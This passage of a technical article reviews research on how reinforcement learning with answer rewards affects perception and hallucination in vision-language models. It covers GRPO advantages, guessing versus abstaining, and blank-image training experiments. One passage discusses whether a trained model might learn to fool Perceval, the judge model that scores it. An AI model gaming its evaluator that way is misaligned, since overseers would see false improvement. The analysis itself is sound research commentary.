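| The wall clock shows 4:00 and the cake is due at 4:20 | 20 minutes | 0 | −0.82 |
| The clock is too small to read | None | 0 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The invented display gets the same boost as the correct reading of the clock, because every token in an answer shares one advantage. The third answer also reads the clock correctly, but training makes that reading less likely because the sum was wrong.

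Such accidents may average out over many questions if accurate perception leads to correct answers more often than invention does. But if the questions can often be answered from the text alone, the reward does little to train the model to use the image.

The model learns nothing about correctness from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is zero. If each answer has a probability p of being right, a group of five contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. This probability is 94% when p is 0.5 but only 10% when p is 0.02.

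### Why the reward favours guessing

The fifth answer in the table would be sensible if the clock were too small to read, but it would still receive no reward. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, and abstaining has a reward of 0, so guessing never has a lower expected reward than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) make this argument about the training and testing of language models in general. When the question is about the image, a wrong guess stated as fact is a hallucination.

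A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c, the expected reward for guessing is p − c(1 − p), which is above zero only when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 raises the break-even point to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

In GRPO, however, the penalty has no effect on a group in which every answer is a guess. With one right answer and four wrong ones, the advantages are +2 and −0.5 whether a wrong answer earns 0 or −1, because GRPO rescales the rewards. If the group instead has one right answer, three wrong ones and one abstention, a penalty of 1 raises the advantage of abstaining from −0.5, the same as for a wrong answer, to +0.5. So a model that never abstains can't learn to do so from the penalty alone. Its developers would first have to get it to abstain occasionally,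 for instance by fine-tuning it on examples.

### Reasoning models against their base model

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, May 2025) compared eight open reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL, the base model for all eight. On five sets of questions about what an image shows, all eight did worse than the base model of the same size. On four of the sets, the base model scored highest, models trained only by reinforcement learning came next, and models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning scored lowest.

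Liu and colleagues describe this as an increase in hallucination, but they mostly measured wrong answers. In their benchmark, RH-Bench, a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. GPT-4o grades open-ended answers against a reference, using MMHal-Bench's scale and cut-off, so a low grade counts as a hallucination. By this standard, a model that counts three people when there are four has hallucinated, and one that declines to answer may have too. The results are better evidence that the models became less accurate on perception questions than that they invented more.

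They also can't show which part of the training was responsible, because the models differed in training data as well as method. The same was true of Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner, the segmentation models that reason before they draw a mask. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did no controlled retraining. The table shows their results for the 7B models on RH-Bench, which has 500 perception questions and 500 reasoning questions.

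| Model | Training | Perception | Reasoning | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | RL only | 63.3% | 50.4% | 0.52 |
| Ocean-R1 | RL only | 62.3% | 51.8% | 0.63 |
| MM-Eureka | RL only | 62.0% | 54.0% | 0.55 |
| MM-R1 | RL only | 60.3% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| OpenVLThinker | Fine-tuning, then RL | 59.2% | 48.9% | 0.54 |
| R1-OneVision | Fine-tuning, then RL | 55.7% | 44.2% | 0.46 |

The two models with supervised fine-tuning have the lowest perception scores, but this is a small sample. Among the three 3B models, the one with supervised fine-tuning beat one of the two without it.

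### How long the model reasons

Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning. Their main method takes the average difference between a model's internal states during long and short reasoning, then adds a multiple of that difference to its internal states as it writes. In most cases, accuracy rose with length, then fell. Mathematical questions benefited from longer reasoning than perception questions did.

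When the model left its reasoning section empty, its accuracy fell on both kinds of question, so the written reasoning can't be the only cause of the models' lower perception scores. The decline at greater lengths is also hard to interpret, because adding a large vector to a model's internal states may damage its answers in ways unrelated to length. However, Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern with two other methods, a limit on tokens and a prompt to continue.

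RH-AUC, the last column in the table, summarises how perception and reasoning change together. The researchers test a model at several lengths, rescale its reasoning scores (R) and perception scores (H) to run from 0 to 1, sort the results by R, and calculate the area under the curve. Each neighbouring pair of points adds

(R₂ − R₁) × (H₁ + H₂) ÷ 2

Suppose a model scores 40%, 46% and 50% on reasoning at three lengths, and 62%, 60% and 52% on perception. The rescaled scores are 0, 0.6 and 1 for reasoning, and 1, 0.8 and 0 for perception. The area is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.70. A higher value means the model keeps more of its perception accuracy as its reasoning improves.

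If the scores are rescaled separately for each model, however, a second model that scored 20 points lower on everything would also get 0.70. The published scores are consistent with this problem. Ocean-R1-3B has an RH-AUC of 0.53 and ThinkLite-VL-7B has 0.52, although ThinkLite-VL-7B scores more than ten points higher on perception and almost five points higher on reasoning. RH-AUC describes the shape of a trade-off, so readers who want to know how often a model is wrong need the separate accuracies.

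### Video-R1 and the shift towards yes

Later comparisons also found lower scores on some but not all hallucination tests. In one comparison, Gong and colleagues tested Video-R1 and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL, on VideoHallucer's paired questions.

| Model | Basic questions right | Hallucinated questions right | Both right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.58% | 68.83% | 49.58% | 1.15 |
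| Video-R1 | 81.08% | 55.50% | 42.58% | 1.02 |

The correct answer is yes to a basic question and no to a hallucinated one, so the first column is the hit rate and 100% minus the second column is the false-alarm rate. The last column gives d′, which is calculated from these two rates and measures how well a model distinguishes what is present from what is absent. Video-R1's false-alarm rate was 44.5%, up from 31.2%, but its hit rate was also higher.

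Most of this difference comes from a greater tendency to answer yes. If d′ had stayed at 1.15 while the hit rate rose to 81.08%, the false-alarm rate would have risen to about 39%. The greater tendency to answer yes therefore accounts for roughly 8 of the 13 additional points, and poorer discrimination accounts for the other 5. This split is approximate because the estimate assumes bell curves of equal width and treats all the questions as equally hard.

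A readiness to say yes doesn't explain the errors in Video-R1's descriptions, though. On ARGUS, its hallucination cost was 66.2, compared with 51.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its omission cost was also slightly higher (83.6 against 81.6), so it wasn't hallucinating more in exchange for omitting less. Yet Video-R1 answered more questions correctly on CG-Bench (35.3% against 32.2%) and on two other video benchmarks. Someone who looked only at those scores would conclude that the training had improved its understanding of video.

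The size of the decline is uncertain. Pan and colleagues also tested both models on VideoHallucer, and Video-R1 scored only 1.4 points below the base model (45.1 against 46.5). In the same comparison, Video-R1 scored higher than the base model on POPE (85.5 against 84.4).

They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves, which gives a closer comparison of methods. Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO both lowered the model's scores on both tests. The VideoHallucer score fell to 43.5 with supervised fine-tuning and 42.3 with GRPO, and the POPE score fell to 82.2 and 83.6, respectively. So reinforcement learning lowered the score more on VideoHallucer and supervised fine-tuning lowered it more on POPE, which doesn't match the consistent order that Liu and colleagues found.

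### False statements in the reasoning

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, had R1-Onevision-7B, one of the models with supervised fine-tuning, describe photographs. They then scored its reasoning and its final answer separately with CHAIR. The two hallucination rates had a correlation above 0.96.

They conclude that errors in the reasoning cause errors in the answer. This is plausible, since the model generates the answer with its reasoning in context, but a difficult photograph would also cause errors in both. Researchers could separate the two explanations by inserting a false object into the reasoning, or removing one, and checking whether the answer changes.

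Ma and colleagues also divided the reasoning into ordinary steps and "divergent" ones, in which the model makes associations instead of describing what it sees. GPT-5 labelled the steps and three people checked the labels. The hallucination rate was about five times as high in the divergent steps. The definition partly explains this, because a step that moves away from the image has more chances to mention something that isn't there. But the distinction is useful for locating errors. When the researchers made the model less likely to choose words that its image tokens supported only diffusely, the share of descriptions with a false object fell by about 30%.

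### Training on blank and random images

If answer-reward training teaches a model to use images, it should work much better with the right images than without them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026), using a method they call Hallucination-as-Cue. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,100 geometry problems, using GRPO with groups of five answers. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank image or a diagram from another problem. In others they kept the diagrams but removed the conditions and the question from the text.

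The table shows average accuracy on four other benchmarks of visual mathematics, with the correct images and full text at test time.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72% | 50.89% |
| Correct images | 44.74% | 53.52% |
| Random images | 42.45% | 54.23% |
| Blank images | 42.25% | 53.15% |
| Correct images, text removed | 42.34% | 53.51% |

The correct images clearly helped the 3B model, since blank ones produced only half as much improvement. For the 7B model, blank images produced 86% as much improvement as the correct ones, and random images did 0.7 points better than the correct ones. That lead is too small to show that wrong diagrams are better, but the correct ones evidently added little.

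The result was similar when Zhang and colleagues trained on two other datasets. The 3B model scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher with correct images than with blank ones. The 7B model scored half a point higher with correct images on one dataset and almost half a point lower on the other.

A model can learn from a blank image because some of its answers are still right. At the start of training, the 7B model solved 9.7% of the geometry problems with blank diagrams, through luck or because the text was enough. GRPO reinforced those answers, and the share rose to 14.1%. Some of the reinforced reasoning was sound algebra about an invented diagram, and that algebra is useful when a real diagram is available.

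Zhang and colleagues' test with blank images doesn't support their further conclusion that current training leads models "to rely more heavily on textual priors".

| Model | Correct test images | Blank test images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 39.72% | 23.82% | 15.90 |
| 3B, trained with correct images | 44.74% | 26.12% | 18.62 |
| 7B, untrained | 50.89% | 29.20% | 21.69 |
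| 7B, trained with correct images | 53.52% | 30.68% | 22.84 |
| 7B, trained with blank images | 53.15% | 31.54% | 21.61 |

Blank test images lowered the 7B model's accuracy slightly more after training (22.84 points) than before (21.69 points), though it kept 57% of its accuracy in both cases. The 3B model also lost more after training. If training had made the 7B model depend more on text, blank images should have lowered its accuracy less. The MathVerse results are better evidence for a bias towards text. Ordinary training raised the 7B model's accuracy by 5.0 points on problems that give most of the information in words, and by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the other kinds.

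None of these benchmarks counts unsupported statements. In this experiment, "hallucination" means reasoning the model produces when part of the input is missing, so the results concern what the model learned from and don't measure how often it makes things up in ordinary use.

### Using an image without having learned from images

Ye, Jiang and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with more controls in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (October 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, with three runs per condition. Training with the correct diagrams raised accuracy on new problems by 23.8 points, from 17.5%. Training with grey rectangles instead raised it by 12.5 points, and training with no image raised it by 13.7. For the 7B model, training with grey rectangles produced 78% of the improvement seen with the correct diagrams, with an uncertainty range of 64% to 92%.

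Ye and colleagues checked whether the models had improved only by learning to write their answers in a form that the grading program could read. On the 497 problems where the untrained model already answered in that form, the models trained without diagrams still had about half of the full improvement.

These improvements almost disappeared when the researchers removed the diagrams at test time, with every version gaining less than five points over the untrained model. But a model can need the image to use a skill that it didn't learn from images. A model that has become better at algebra, for example, will solve more geometry problems, but only if it can still read the lengths from the diagram. The blank-image test therefore shows whether an answer depends on the image, but it can't show that training improved the model's vision.

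Ye and colleagues then tested particular visual skills with pairs of plots that differed in one fact. As with HallusionBench's question pairs, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both plots. When an arrow marked the point to read, training on geometry with real diagrams raised the 3B model's accuracy by 14.3 points, and training with grey rectangles raised it by 13.8. When the model had to find a named point before reading its coordinate, accuracy changed by +1.8 and −2.8 points respectively, so the training had hardly improved its ability to locate points.

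Longer training made that ability worse. In two runs of 400 steps with real diagrams, accuracy on geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy on the named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The researchers also trained the vision encoder in these runs, which may have contributed to the decline. Under ordinary training with real diagrams, the 7B model's accuracy on named points instead rose by 3.5 percentage points.

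### Why reasoning improves more than perception

The cake example suggests why the reward does so little for perception: a correct reading of the clock receives no reward if the sum is wrong. If a model transcribes a diagram correctly in 80 of 100 attempts and, independently, reasons soundly in 30, it will reach the right answer in about 24. The reward then goes to only 24 of the 80 correct transcriptions, compared with 24 of the 30 attempts with sound reasoning, so it gives little information about which transcriptions were good.

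*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B. The researchers gave each model pictures of Sudoku grids and of networks to colour so that no two linked nodes shared a colour. The model transcribed each picture, then solved the puzzle. To test reasoning alone, the researchers supplied the correct transcription.

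Training that rewards correct final answers improved reasoning more than perception for both models on both tasks. The reward correlated more strongly with correct reasoning (0.65 to 1.00) than with correct perception (0.34 to 0.43).

Wu and colleagues also considered a different explanation, that the transcription has little influence on training because it makes up only about 2% of the text. This seemed to explain a similar imbalance in supervised fine-tuning, where giving the transcription more weight helped. In reinforcement learning, the same change made perception much worse. With the most extreme weighting they tried, the share of correct transcriptions on the network task fell from 22.6% to 2.2%. Extra weight doesn't help if the reward is a poor guide to which transcriptions are correct.

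### Adding a reward for perception

A more direct remedy is to reward perception separately. Wu and colleagues used

reward = α × correct transcription + (1 − α) × correct final answer

They tried several values of α and reported the best one above zero for each model and task.

| Task and model | Answer reward only | With perception reward |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, Qwen3-VL-2B | 18.8% | 22.4% |
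| Networks, InternVL3.5-2B | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| Sudoku, Qwen3-VL-2B | 50.6% | 56.6% |
| Sudoku, InternVL3.5-2B | 40.2% | 38.6% |

Final accuracy improved in three of the four cases and fell in the fourth. Each test had only 500 puzzles, so differences of two to four points could be due to chance. Choosing the best α also makes the improvement look larger. Perception remained poor. For Qwen on the network task, an equal mix of the two rewards raised the share of correct transcriptions only from 22.6% to 25.4%, and reasoning accuracy fell by one point.

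Ordinary images have no perfect transcription to compare with, so developers need a substitute. Wu and colleagues found that a score from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image, was almost unrelated to whether a transcription was correct. Grades from a stronger model correlated with correctness at 0.72 to 0.96. When they used a stronger model's grades to train on real images, accuracy rose by about one point on two reasoning benchmarks but stayed at 63.6% on HallusionBench, the only hallucination test they included.

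Even without the perception reward, answer-reward training raised the HallusionBench score from 61.2% to 63.6%, which is another reason not to assume that such training always increases hallucination. Supervised fine-tuning with automatically balanced weights scored slightly higher, at 64.5%, without any reinforcement learning.

*Seeing with You* (2026) describes two other versions of this idea. Perception-R1 scores the accuracy of the visual evidence in a model's reasoning, and CapRL rewards a caption if a text-only model can answer questions from it. CapRL resembles the caption reward of Pan and colleagues and has the same weakness.

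### Penalising individual false statements

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, tried to correct GRPO's habit of giving a whole answer one advantage. They trained a judge named Perceval to compare each claim in the reasoning with the image and return the exact words that are false. For those words, they changed the advantage to

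new advantage = advantage − α × |advantage|

With α at 0.1, the value that worked best, the invented oven display in the earlier example would have an advantage of 1.10 instead of 1.22. Training would still make the false statement more likely, though by slightly less. Because α can't exceed 1, the method never gives a negative advantage to a false statement in a correct answer. It works more as intended in wrong answers, where it increases the penalty on the false words.

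On V\*, a test of finding small objects in detailed photographs, the 3B model scored 80.1% with ordinary GRPO and 83.3% with α at 0.1, but 78.5% with a stronger penalty, α at 0.3. Min and colleagues suggest that the stronger penalty also punished harmless words within the marked passages.

V\* has 191 questions, so the 3B model's improvement from 80.1% to 83.3% is six more correct answers. The 7B model gained four. Most of the other scores also rose by a few points at most, and the 7B model did slightly worse at reading charts. Ordinary GRPO had a much larger effect, raising the 3B model's score on V\* from 60.7% to 80.1%, probably because many of the training questions required the model to find an object in a photograph.

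Min and colleagues did not test the models on a benchmark designed to measure hallucination. They report that the share of answers that Perceval flagged fell during training and then levelled off, and they argue that it would have kept falling if the model had been learning to fool Perceval. But Perceval both guided the training and measured its success, so the training may have reduced only the errors that Perceval can detect.

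The researchers also used the judge after training. When it flagged a false claim, they cut the answer off just before that claim and had the model continue from there. With up to 16 rounds of this, the 3B model scored 89.5% on V\*, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote among 16 answers.

### Questions that require looking

The large effect of ordinary GRPO on V\* suggests that the choice of training questions may matter more than changes to the reward. Ye and colleagues tested this by designing questions that a model can't answer without finding something in the image. Each image is a plot of labelled points. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is at (−1, −1) in the original plot and at (6, −1) in an edited copy, so the answer changes from −1 to 6.

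They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,880 such questions with ordinary GRPO, rewarding only a correct answer in the right format. On new plots with 20 points, more than in any training plot, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training with grey rectangles produced almost no improvement, unlike on the geometry problems. The model also became better at finding named points, a task it had not trained on.

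The researchers then kept the plots but added a caption from which the model could read the answer. The model trained with captions earned almost the same reward during training as the one trained without them. But when tested without captions after 30 steps, it had improved by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the other model. Including an image in the training data is not enough to teach a model to use it if the text offers an easier way to earn the reward.

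Training on plots alone lowered accuracy on a varied set of ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When plots made up one third of the training data, accuracy on those questions was 51.9%, and the model kept more than 80% of the improvement on plots. Each mixture had only one training run.

The vision encoder stayed frozen during training, so the model received the same image tokens before and after. The information needed to find the points must already have been in those tokens, and the language model learned to use it. Ye and colleagues have not yet tried the method on photographs, where it is much harder to make sure a question can't be answered from the text. They also did not test whether a model trained this way invents fewer objects when it describes a scene.
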